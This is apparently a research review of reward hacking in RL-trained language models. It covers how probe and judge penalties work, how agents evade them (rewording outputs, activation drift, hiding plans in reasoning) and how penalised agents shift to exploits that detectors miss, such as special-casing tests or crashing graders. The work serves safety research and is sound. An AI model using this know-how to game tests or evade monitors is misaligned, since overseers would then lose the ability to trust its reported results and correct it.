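Jiang and colleagues tried a wider range of penalty weights, with λ between 0.5 and 10, and measured how much reward honest solutions lost to the penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps on 200 programming problems. Each step used a group of eight rollouts on one problem. The model could not edit the tests, so it cheated by printing the expected outputs or recognising the test inputs. The task reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, and the penalty was proportional to the detector's score.

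They compared two kinds of activation probe. A code probe reads the activations that the model computes while writing its solution. A self-report probe adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" after the solution, then reads the activations at the end of that answer.

In the runs below, some training problems had a visible test with a wrong expected output, so no honest solution could pass. The researchers measured cheating on 60 other problems with correct tests. The cheating rate is the percentage of passing solutions that cheated, and the honest pass rate is the percentage of all attempts that passed without cheating.

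| λ | Cheating, code probe | Cheating, self-report | Honest passes, code probe | Honest passes, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 52.5 | 9.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 38.8 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 27.4 | 28.5 |

An honest pass here is a solution that passed the visible tests without a shortcut. When λ was 2 or more, only 16–18% of all attempts were honest passes that also passed the hidden tests, which means many honest passes were still wrong.

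The weak penalties failed for the reason shown in the group of eight. At λ = 0.5, the code probe gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.88 and failures 0.16, so a cheating pass still earned a reward of 0.56, against −0.08 for a failure. On the problems with a wrong test, where an honest agent always fails, cheating and failing earn the same reward when λ is 1 / (0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4. For the self-report probe, which gave cheating solutions lower scores, this break-even weight is about 1.9.

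This doesn't explain why the code probe did so much worse than the self-report probe at λ = 0.5, since the code probe's higher scores meant a larger penalty for cheating. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference either. At λ = 1, with further training (steps 260–360), models trained with the code probe no longer cheated on the separate problems, while 51% of passes from models trained with the self-report probe were still cheats. Only six seeds of each ran that long, and their results varied widely.

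Raising the penalty weight λ far above break-even gained little. On training problems with only correct tests, the code probe reduced cheating to 2.4% at λ = 2 and 4.7% at λ = 10, with honest passes at 28.7% at both weights. Cheating with the self-report probe at λ = 2 was 15.5% across eight seeds in the main results but 2.8% across four seeds in an appendix, so a few seeds must have had a large effect.

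The high weight had a drawback that was hard to see at 120 steps. The table gives the average penalty on honest passing solutions during steps 61–120, in units where a pass is worth 1.

| Training problems and weight | Code probe | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests, λ = 10 | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| Some wrong tests, λ = 10 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Correct tests, λ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

With the self-report probe at λ = 10, the penalty for an honest pass on problems with correct tests was about twice its reward. Only 2.9% of these solutions scored 0.5 or more, so a flat penalty with that threshold would have averaged 0.29 across them. Most of the actual penalty came from low scores, which a proportional penalty includes by design.

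When the researchers continued ten of these runs for each probe, the models trained with the self-report probe increasingly submitted no code. The share of empty solutions rose from 41% at step 120 to 74% at step 240 and 90% at step 360, while honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. With the code probe, 21% of solutions were empty at step 360 and 21.8% of attempts were honest passes. By then, no passing solution was a cheat under either penalty, so the two would have looked equally successful if judged only by the rate of cheating.

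Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with a penalty on honest code that exceeds the reward for passing. The average penalty alone can't establish that, because a penalty applied equally to every rollout in a group has no effect under GRPO. The agent gains from submitting nothing only if an empty file gets a lower detector score than honest code, as the trivial programs did in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

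The researchers tried to fix the self-report penalty by changing its form and, separately, by refitting the probe on corrected labels. The original labels had marked many unexamined failed attempts as honest. All of these runs used λ = 10 and problems with correct tests, and the values are percentages.

| Penalty | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Honest passes, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 260–360 | Honest passes, steps 260–360 |
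|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, proportional | 3.8 | 26.7 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Self-report, floor at 0.5 | 4.9 | 34.8 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Self-report, standardised in the group | 3.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Self-report, proportional, better labels | 3.9 | 32.8 | 0.5 | 26.2 |
| Code probe, proportional, better labels | 1.5 | 30.8 | 0.8 | 19.9 |

The floor preserved more honest passes but allowed more cheating late in training. Standardising did not prevent the collapse, which is expected because it penalises whichever honest solution scores highest. Only three of those runs continued to step 360. Better labels helped the self-report probe most. It then kept slightly more honest passes than the code probe, though that difference could be due to chance.

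A simpler detector, based on 22 features of the submitted files, such as whether the expected outputs appear in the code, also did well. With a proportional penalty at λ = 10, cheating was 1.2% and honest passes were 33.3% over steps 140–240, compared with 0.5% and 24.5% for the code probe with better labels. Using only seven of the features raised cheating to 4.7%.

A lower weight also reduced the damage from the original self-report probe. At λ = 2, honest passes were 16.8% over steps 260–360, compared with 6.2% at λ = 10, and cheating was below 1% in both cases. But by then the average penalty on honest passes had risen to 0.75, so a longer run might have suffered the same damage. Developers can watch for this by tracking the penalty on honest solutions and the share of empty solutions throughout training, alongside the rate of detected hacks.

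## How detectors lose accuracy when agents are trained against them

Developers usually measure a detector's recall before training, on a fixed collection of hacks. During training, the penalty lowers the reward for hacks the detector catches, so the agent shifts toward hacks the detector misses, which still earn full reward. Recall can therefore fall even though the detector stays the same.

Suppose an agent cheats in two ways. One makes up 90% of its hacks, and the detector flags it 95% of the time. The other makes up 10%, and the detector flags it 5% of the time. Overall recall is 86%. If a hack always earns 1, honest work succeeds 35% of the time and there are no false positives, the break-even weight is 0.65 / 0.86, or about 0.76. A penalty weight of 1.5 looks ample, but the average rewards show a problem:

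| Behaviour | Average reward at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Common hack | −0.43 |
| Rare hack | 0.93 |
| Honest work | 0.35 |

Training eliminates the common hack and reinforces the rare one. Once only the rare hack remains, the detector's recall is 5%, and the penalty λ would have to exceed 13 for honest work to get a higher average reward. If the detector instead missed 14% of all hacks at random, both hacks would get a lower average reward (−0.29) than honest work.

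### Random and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues' simulated detectors in the coding environment make only random errors, so they can be used to test this idea. Most runs with a real probe or judge ended in hacking. The model solved slightly more problems after training with the judge than before, and slightly fewer after training with the probe. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

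The 90% detector's result is partly due to its higher recall, since it catches 90% of hacks and the judge caught only 67%. The 70% detector is better evidence because it catches about as many hacks as the judge did. It flags 30% of honest rollouts, compared with 3.5% for the judge, so by the break-even formula it should have done worse. It did at least as well, probably because its errors had no pattern for the model to learn. However, the judge did badly, so doing at least as well is not a strong result.

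When a detector misses a hack at random, that hack is rewarded, but the agent gains nothing by favouring it because the detector is as likely to catch it next time as any other. Real detectors make systematic errors because they respond to features of the rollout, so similar rollouts get similar scores. Developers can't make those errors random, but they can sort their test hacks by kind and measure recall for each. The lowest recall is probably a better guide to recall after training than the average.

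### Two ways to evade a probe

An agent can evade an activation probe by producing hacks that the probe already misses, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. In representation evasion, training changes the model's activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score.

A probe can miss a hack because of the rollout's text or because training has changed how the model represents that text. To tell which, the researchers run the text through both the trained and original models and apply the probe to each model's activations. If the probe misses the hack even on the original model's activations, the text alone accounts for the miss. If the score is lower on the trained model's activations, training has changed the representation. They call the difference between the two scores representation drift. Scores range from 0 to 1, and drift averaged −0.24 in the ordinary probe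 runs.

In all the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe already had. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become its main behaviour. A developer who examined only the finished model would find the shift and could easily mistake it for the cause.

Representation drift is a concern because other tools that read the model's activations may stop working too. In these runs, the drift was fairly local. The penalty used a probe at layer 22 of 36. Probes trained on the same data showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and slightly higher scores at layers 27 and 35. A second probe at a distant layer, kept out of the penalty, might therefore have stayed useful, though even without drift it might not have caught the hacks.

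Activations can also drift when the agent isn't hacking. In one run with a low threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of rollouts, though all of them were honest. The model never began to hack during the 400 steps, but the penalties for these false positives shifted its activations until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe appeared to have become more accurate on the training rollouts, but its recall on a fixed set of hacks from other runs had fallen from 89% to 48%.

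The ordinary coding probe had learned from examples of deception unrelated to the task. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from three runs without a detector, and it caught 92% of the hacks in a test set. They then repeated those runs with the same random seeds and a penalty based on the new probe. The model didn't hack in any of them, and its activations didn't drift. The probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, but the average drift there was −0.32, at least as large as with the ordinary probe. Since a seed mainly sets the order of the training problems, a small change in training was enough for the model to learn to evade the probe. Some of the problems used in these runs may also have been in the probe's training data, which would have improved its results. Training a large model once to collect its hacks and then again in exactly the same way would usually cost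 too much.

### How judges lost accuracy

A judge reads only the text of a response, so the agent can evade it only by changing what it writes. Wong and colleagues used a language model to list traits of the responses and tested which were associated with the judge's errors. Sections explaining the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a detector and 29% with the judge, even though the judge's instructions said not to trust explanations or comments. The share of hacks that printed labeled test results, which can make a replaced test look like an ordinary one, rose from 5% to 21%.

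Both traits were only weakly correlated with the judge's errors (about −0.03), so neither can explain much of the lost accuracy by itself. The strongest association was with comments conceding that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient, and the judge was better at catching hacks that included them (a correlation of 0.17). These comments appeared in 42% of hacks without a detector but only 6% with the judge. The drop in these admissions may have mattered more than the added explanations. The evidence is tentative because the analysis treats rollouts as independent, although those from the same run resemble each other.

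Checking the results with a different judge may not avoid this loss of accuracy. In three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. Three judges that had played no part in training, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, dropped by 34%, 33% and 30% on the same runs. The estimates are imprecise (the range for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%), but all three judges clearly shared some of the weaknesses the agent had learned to exploit. They all used the same prompt, and the researchers suggest that better prompts or stronger judges might have produced different results.

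Across the four judges used in the penalty, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training, and the agent hacked less. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B performed almost identically, with accuracies of 85.2% and 85.7% and recall of 67% each. But models trained with GLM 5.1 went on to solve 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, possibly because GLM 5.1 then gave more weight to the agent's justifications.

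### Why an earlier version looked more promising

The same researchers published an earlier version of the coding experiments in December 2025, with nearly the opposite result for probes. They trained for 200 steps with three seeds per setup, and no run with a probe penalty learned to hack. The probe was about 80% accurate during training, yet it prevented hacking better than a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, for which one of three runs hacked. They suggested that the probe might be responding to something that comes before a hack. A judge with much lower accuracy also gave some protection.

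In the later experiments, which used 400 steps and ten seeds, simulated detectors did better than real ones. Longer training gives an agent more time to find a detector's errors, but that may not be the whole explanation, because the probe and the judge also changed. Luck may also have contributed. If half of all runs with a given penalty eventually hack, all three runs in a set of three will avoid hacking one time in eight.

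*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which uses the same model and similar coding and medical environments, also reports encouraging results. With the best interventions, the model performed about as well as one trained without the loophole, and hacking didn't increase significantly. However, the paper reports that imperfect detectors and variation between runs remained a problem.

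### Medical advice and biographies

Some detectors fail in training because they were already inaccurate before it. One example is the ordinary probe in Wong and colleagues' medical environment, where the hack is to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In validation, the probe caught only 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers. Lowering the threshold raised its recall to 75% and its false-positive rate to 48%. The gap between the two rates, which determines the break-even weight, grew from about 8 to 27 percentage points.

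Adding easier problems and screening made the probe effective. The ordinary judge started with a recall of only 14% but reduced hacking somewhat. A more capable judge, with a lower threshold and easier problems, cut the hacking rate by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Each change helped, for both the probe and the judge.

In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward adds up scores for detail (the number of factual claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) and quality. The loophole is that detail counts double. The model could earn more by adding true facts, but it learns to invent them. This table gives the average scores on test biographies, each out of 1.

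| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, ordinary judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, ordinary probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

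The improved judge eliminated the hacking, and tests without each change showed that the lower threshold and the more capable judge were both necessary. But the researchers counted a biography as a hack only if its detail score was above 0.7 and its correctness was below 0.2. The biographies were still less accurate than those from the model trained without the loophole.

The probe failed in both versions. Even with the lower threshold, it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, down from 68% in validation. It had also flagged 32% of acceptable biographies in validation. If that rate stayed the same during training, the probe flagged hacks no more often than honest work, and no penalty weight could have made honest work earn more reward than hacking. Screening and easier problems could not fix the probe's failure to tell hacks from honest work.

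### What the detector reads

How an agent can evade a detector depends on what the detector reads. If the detector reads a log of actions, such as which files the agent opened or changed, the agent can lower its score only by acting differently, either by giving up the exploit or by finding a route that the rules don't cover. If the detector reads the final output, the agent can keep the exploit and change the wording or presentation around it. This happened with the judges above and with the word-frequency classifier that Jiang and colleagues used, where most of the agent's shortcuts no longer had comments.

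Written reasoning is easier still to change, because an agent can often take the same actions whatever it writes beforehand. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized a model when a detector found a plan to hack in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering. Cundy and Gleave (2025), summarizing this work in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, say the model's reasoning changed to avoid triggering the detector. Wong and colleagues describe the same work as evidence that such a penalty can also fail to stop the hacking. Developers could then have an agent that still hacks but no longer writes down its plans.

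According to Wong and colleagues, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning can become obfuscated even when the detector reads only the output. Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may therefore not be enough to preserve it as evidence. A plausible reason is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training that makes the output look innocent may also affect the reasoning. Wong and colleagues can't test this in their experiments because they trained their model without written reasoning.

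Reasoning can also fail to reveal hacking when there is no penalty. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the models had to stay within a word limit but earned a reward for exceeding it. In another, they had to judge two equally good answers fairly but earned more for favouring one developer's model. In a coding task, they earned the reward by passing some of the tests and failing others. The models learned to hack in 59–100% of their answers, depending on the task, but a language model that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about keeping its answer short and then write three times the limit.

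In Thaman's benchmark, by contrast, 72% of the exploit episodes with visible reasoning included an explicit rationale. Perhaps an agent has to plan to find a shortcut in a file system, while a model can write too much without planning to. If so, reasoning is better evidence of complex exploits than of simple habits.

Yan and Hewitt also made the reasoning more informative. They showed rollouts with different rewards to a language model, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added the description to the prompt during training. The trained models then mentioned the real reward more often in their reasoning, and two measures of how well a detector could use this reasoning rose by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points. This could give a detector that reads reasoning a much higher starting recall, though it doesn't remove the incentive to hack.

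Training can change an agent's activations as well as its text, though activations seem harder for the agent to change because it doesn't write them. Wong and colleagues recount that Gupta and Jenner saw training change activations in 2025, when the probe's score was the main part of the reward. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reported the same effect when the probe's score was part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The training algorithm can then compute exactly which changes in the activations would lower the score, whereas an ordinary penalty gives it only one number per rollout. Contrary to the earlier work, Wong and colleagues found that even this single number was enough to shift the activations.

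Developers can block this route by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations for a given text never change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* while training Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct false claims in its answers. Their probes estimated whether each retraction or correction had resolved the error, and the score formed part of the reward. After 360 steps, the probes still selected good corrections, equally well on the frozen model's activations and the trained model's. With the full system, which also used the probes to find doubtful claims and choose the best of 32 corrections, the model produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims by default.

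Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might still lead to evasion. Their task also put less pressure on the probes than a reward-hacking penalty does, because the model earned no separate reward for keeping a false claim, whereas invented facts earned high reward in the biography environment. Their probes were also better matched to the task, because they were trained on the same model's answers to the same kind of question, while the biography probe was trained on unrelated text. Using a frozen copy also means that developers have to run a second model alongside the one they are training.

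### When a penalty makes the agent honest

According to Wong and colleagues, training against a probe in the experiments in *The Obfuscation Atlas* produced honest models in some cases and evasive ones in others, both with penalties and with direct training through the probe. Two of its authors had already studied which conditions favour honesty.

In that earlier work, Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions whose answers were in the prompt, such as whether an app had recently had an incident. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted this information. A probe flagged likely lies in a collection of example answers. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They used these scores to label which answer was preferable, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained Llama against it with GRPO.

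When the probe's recall was below about 70%, the trained models lied in the overwhelming majority of their answers. In one test, 93% of answers were lies when recall was 57%, compared with 8% when recall was 95%. If recall is t, the average value of a lie is 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is less than the value of a true answer whenever t is above one third. This average did not predict the models' behavior because they had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the probe missed.

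The probe always read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the agent could evade it only through its wording. Using a frozen copy evidently doesn't prevent that. But many of the lies still scored higher than true answers and fell just below the threshold. A lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false positives.

Cundy and Gleave found that honesty also depended on how far training allowed the model to move from its starting point. GRPO can subtract a term from the reward that grows as the model's output probabilities depart from those of a reference model:

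training objective = reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and β sets its weight. In this experiment the reference model was honest. When the probe's recall was around 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies at β values below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At the lowest β values, the answers became formulaic. When recall was around 90%, β made much less difference.

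Wong and colleagues used a β of 0.001 in their experiments, which constrained their model only weakly. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the models, tasks and rewards differ. A large β also limits how much the agent can learn about the task, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would use one, since recent training methods use ever lower values.

The amount of exploration during training also mattered. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall when the model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO uses fixed pairs of better and worse answers rather than the model's own attempts, so the model apparently never learned which of its own lies would escape the probe. DPO is of limited use for agents, however, because they usually need to learn from their own attempts at long tasks.

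A penalty applied directly to an agent's reward may be riskier than these results suggest. The GRPO models learned from a reward model that only approximated the detector's decisions. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model access to the exact decisions, the trained models generally became more deceptive at the same recall. A penalty computed from the detector's own score involves no approximation, so the agent gets precise feedback on which hacks escape detection.

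It is also unclear what happens with larger models, since Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend among the models they tested, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Activation probes tend to become more accurate as models grow, which favours honesty. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to learn to reward undetected lies from fewer examples, so the recall needed for honesty may rise as well.

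## How penalised agents shift to exploits that carry no penalty

A penalty leaves the reward unchanged for exploits that the detector doesn't flag, so a penalised agent may switch to one of those instead of becoming honest.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether penalised agents shift to exploits that carry no penalty. Researchers would have to train an agent against detectors for leaked answers, evaluator changes and unsupported answers together, and report how often it used each exploit before and after. For now, the case for a shift is an inference from experiments that each cover part of the question.

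### The closest experiment

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 software repositories with eight kinds of built-in loophole, including tests the agent could edit and logs that exposed answers. Their penalty used four detectors that examined files and running code. The first flagged edits to the tests and scoring files, the second traced reads of data files and environment variables during testing, the third looked for tricks such as forced exits and objects that compare equal to anything, and the fourth reran the code in a clean sandbox. A flagged rollout received no reward. None of the detectors checked whether the agent's work supported its answer.

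The table compares this penalty with other approaches, including the researchers' own method of repairing loopholes as the agent exploits them. All values are percentages of rollouts.

| Approach | Hacks during training | Hacks in the last 10 steps | Hacks on new tasks | Honest successes on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.9 | 66.1 | 83.0 | 9.5 |
| Penalty, LLM judge reading reasoning and code | 39.6 | 68.1 | 86.9 | 11.6 |
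| Penalty, LLM judge reading code only | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Penalty, four execution detectors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Dropping flagged rollouts | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 18.0 |
| Repairing loopholes during training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 19.7 |

A hidden correctness check counted the hacks, so the count would have risen if the agents had switched to an exploit that the detectors missed. It stayed near zero, which is good evidence that a penalty can work without pushing agents to other exploits when the detectors cover the available loopholes.

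But the detectors matched the loopholes unusually well. Lu and colleagues put the 32 repositories whose only weakness was having two or three tests per task into separate runs, so we can learn little from the main comparison about whether a penalised agent would turn to that weakness. They also spread 20 training runs over at least 17 conditions, so most conditions had a single run. Wong and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty can end very differently.

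### Three kinds of shift

An agent can carry out the same exploit by a route that the detector's rules don't list. For example, an agent that used to download the fix for a bug may look for it in the project's Git history or reproduce it from memory. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) examined coding agents on software benchmarks, in some runs with network access blocked. The agents often tried to recover the fix from local Git history but never succeeded. They did succeed from memory, in up to 33.9% of the blocked runs, and a file log would show nothing unusual in those cases. The LLM judges disagreed about recall on up to about a quarter of runs, because recalled code is hard to tell from code the agent worked out. These agents were not in training, so the result shows which routes remain open but not how a penalty changes the choice between them.

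An agent can also exploit the same weakness in more than one way. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), coding agents could see the labels used to evaluate their work. Of the 1,107 rounds that GPT-5.4 classified as exploitative, 52.6% involved copying the labels and 47.0% involved training a model on them, with some involving both. GPT models mostly copied the labels, while Claude models mostly trained on them. Searching the submission for copied labels would miss a model trained on them, but a detector that flags any read of the label file would catch both exploits.

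The largest shift is to a different weakness. An agent that can no longer gain from exposed labels might crash the grader or write a program that recognises the test cases. Adding more label files to the detector's list wouldn't catch these exploits, because they don't involve the labels.

### What the three detectors leave uncovered

The table sets Thaman's six exploit categories against the three detectors.

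| Exploit category | Leaked answers | Evaluator changes | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Denial of evaluation | No | Only if the agent alters a monitored file or setting | No |
| Sequence manipulation | No | No | Usually |
| Leakage | Yes, from listed sources | No | Sometimes |
| Proxy gaming | No | No | Only if the detector checks the content |
| Special-casing | No | No | Rarely |

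An unsupported-answer detector can catch an agent that copied an answer and did none of the analysis. It can also catch some tampering, but a rigged timing script produces a record that appears to support the agent's claim.

Proxy gaming includes exploits of the program that reads the submission. An agent might repeat a field name so that the program reads the wrong value, or leave out a field that the program fills in with a favourable default. The agent does this without changing the evaluator's files, and the submission may contain nothing invented.

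Special-casing is even harder for these detectors to catch. Thaman describes a program that recognises test cases by their file names and returns the expected answers. The agent can write it after reading only the files it is supposed to read. If it reports that the visible tests passed, the record supports that claim. Developers can show that the program doesn't work in general only by running tests that the agent hasn't seen.

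An agent can also disrupt the grader without involving a monitored file, for example by submitting code that uses up all the memory. In Thaman's benchmark, the agent gets no credit if the grader crashes, but a scorer that treats a crash as a pass would reward this exploit.

Sequence manipulation, leakage and tampering make up about 74% of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark, using the chart's figure of 19% for tampering. The other 26% fall into the three categories that the detectors largely miss. Exploits of the kind the detectors miss made up a much larger share of *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 runs in which agents exploited their tasks. The most common exploit, found in 2,243 runs, was a hollow implementation, which presumably has the expected form but doesn't do the work. In 849 runs, the agent met the task's literal requirements but violated its intent. Only 529 runs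 involved reading answer keys or the checker's source code, and 428 involved replacing programs or system libraries. The prompts told the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task, so these counts reflect what agents can find, and a trained agent might choose differently.

### How a rare exploit can take over

A simple model shows how an exploit that carries no penalty could spread. In the model, an agent chooses among several strategies, each used in some share of its rollouts. At every step, training multiplies each share by exp(r), where r is the strategy's average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

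Honest work initially makes up 60% of rollouts and receives an average reward of 0.35. The exploits that the detectors cover start at 39.9% and receive −0.5 after the penalty. One exploit that the detectors don't cover starts at 0.1% and receives 0.9.

| Step | Honest work | Covered exploits | Uncovered exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
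| 12 | 44.9% | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| 15 | 13.6% | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |

At step 5 the penalty looks like a success. Covered exploits have almost disappeared, and honest work accounts for nearly all rollouts. But the uncovered exploit has already grown 25-fold, and it overtakes honest work by step 12. The crossing point is:

steps = ln(honest share / exploit share) / (exploit reward − honest reward)

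In this example, the uncovered exploit overtakes honest work after ln(600) / 0.55, or 11.6 steps. If honest work earned 0.8, the difference in reward would be only 0.1, and the exploit would need 64 steps. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start would add only about four steps to the original 11.6. If honest work earned more than 0.9, the exploit would never overtake it.

The penalty weight λ doesn't appear in this formula. A heavier penalty removes the covered exploits faster, but it doesn't change the rewards for honest work or the uncovered exploit. Removing the covered exploits is what allows the uncovered one to spread. Without any penalty, the covered exploits would earn about 1 and become dominant, and the uncovered exploit would still be below 0.1% at step 12.

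An exploit that the agent never tries keeps a share of zero, because zero multiplied by any reward is still zero. Very rare exploits may also fail to appear during a training run. With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that makes up 0.1% of rollouts has about a 23% chance of appearing in a given step. At 0.001%, it would appear about once every 390 steps.

The steps in this model don't correspond to steps of GRPO training, which can change an agent's behaviour much more slowly. The model also treats the strategies as separate. In a real agent they share the same weights, so a penalty on one exploit could make a second more or less likely even if the agent never tries that second exploit during training.

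### Testing the mechanism

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the starting share and the reward of an exploit together predict which one takes off. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept meaningless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers calculated each pattern's exposure before training:

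exposure = responses per step × share using the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The model produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs from such a model showed no hacking in 300 steps. To study how exploits compete, the researchers planted 14 patterns in the fine-tuning data, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

Hacking then took off in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only six and the highest starting share in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. The uncovered exploit in the worked model would have an exposure of 256 × 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.23, so it would probably not have taken off within 300 steps in this setting.

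Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with one pattern blocked so that it earned nothing. A penalty with a perfect detector would have a similar effect. In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern that had become dominant in the original run. A different pattern replaced it both times, and hacking began only 10 steps later than in the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the remaining two runs, they blocked a pattern that had not become dominant, and the dominant pattern stayed the same.

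The first pattern to become common didn't always stay common. In six runs another pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. This fits the worked model, where an exploit with a large starting share leads early but the one with the higher reward grows faster.

All the hacking occurred on hard problems, which the model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, an accepted exploit is often the only response in its GRPO group to earn a reward, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. These results come from one small model that gives single answers and didn't hack without planted patterns. An agent with a file system has many more possible exploits, and developers may not know which ones to measure.

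*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of such a shift. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a test program that the model could fool by using an always-equal object, forcing an exit, or using a conftest file. After about 180 steps, some 40% of its rollouts were hacks. The researchers then continued training copies of the model, each with two of the three loopholes closed, without telling the model about the change.

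| Loophole left open | Rollouts exploiting it 60 steps later |
|---|---|
| Always-equal object | 61% |
| Conftest file | 54% |
| Forced exit | 49% |

In each of the three copies, the open loophole accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. The model moved to whichever exploit still earned reward, and every copy ended up hacking more than before the other two loopholes were closed.

This experiment tested closed loopholes, which earn nothing, rather than penalised ones. A reliable penalty should push an agent towards other exploits at least as strongly, because it subtracts reward instead of only withholding it. But the model had been hacking for some time, and one that had learned less about the test program might have returned to honest work. All three exploits also attack the same program, so a single detector for evaluator changes could cover them. The experiment doesn't show an agent moving to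 a different kind of exploit, such as from leaked answers to unsupported ones.

Beigi and colleagues also switched one copy to a reward based on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. They restored the original reward 80 steps after the switch, and the model was hacking in a quarter of its rollouts after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Training on the complete tests had suppressed the behaviour without removing what the model had learned, so a penalised agent might also return to hacking quickly if it found an exploit that increased its reward.

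Some warning preceded each shift. The researchers regularly showed the model a finished solution and asked whether the tests would accept it and why. Its answers showed a better understanding of the open loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting that loophole more often.

### Harder tasks and combined exploits

Exploits also become more attractive when honest work gets harder. Thaman built a harder version of each task, with 2–10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. The table gives the percentage of runs with an exploit.

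| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

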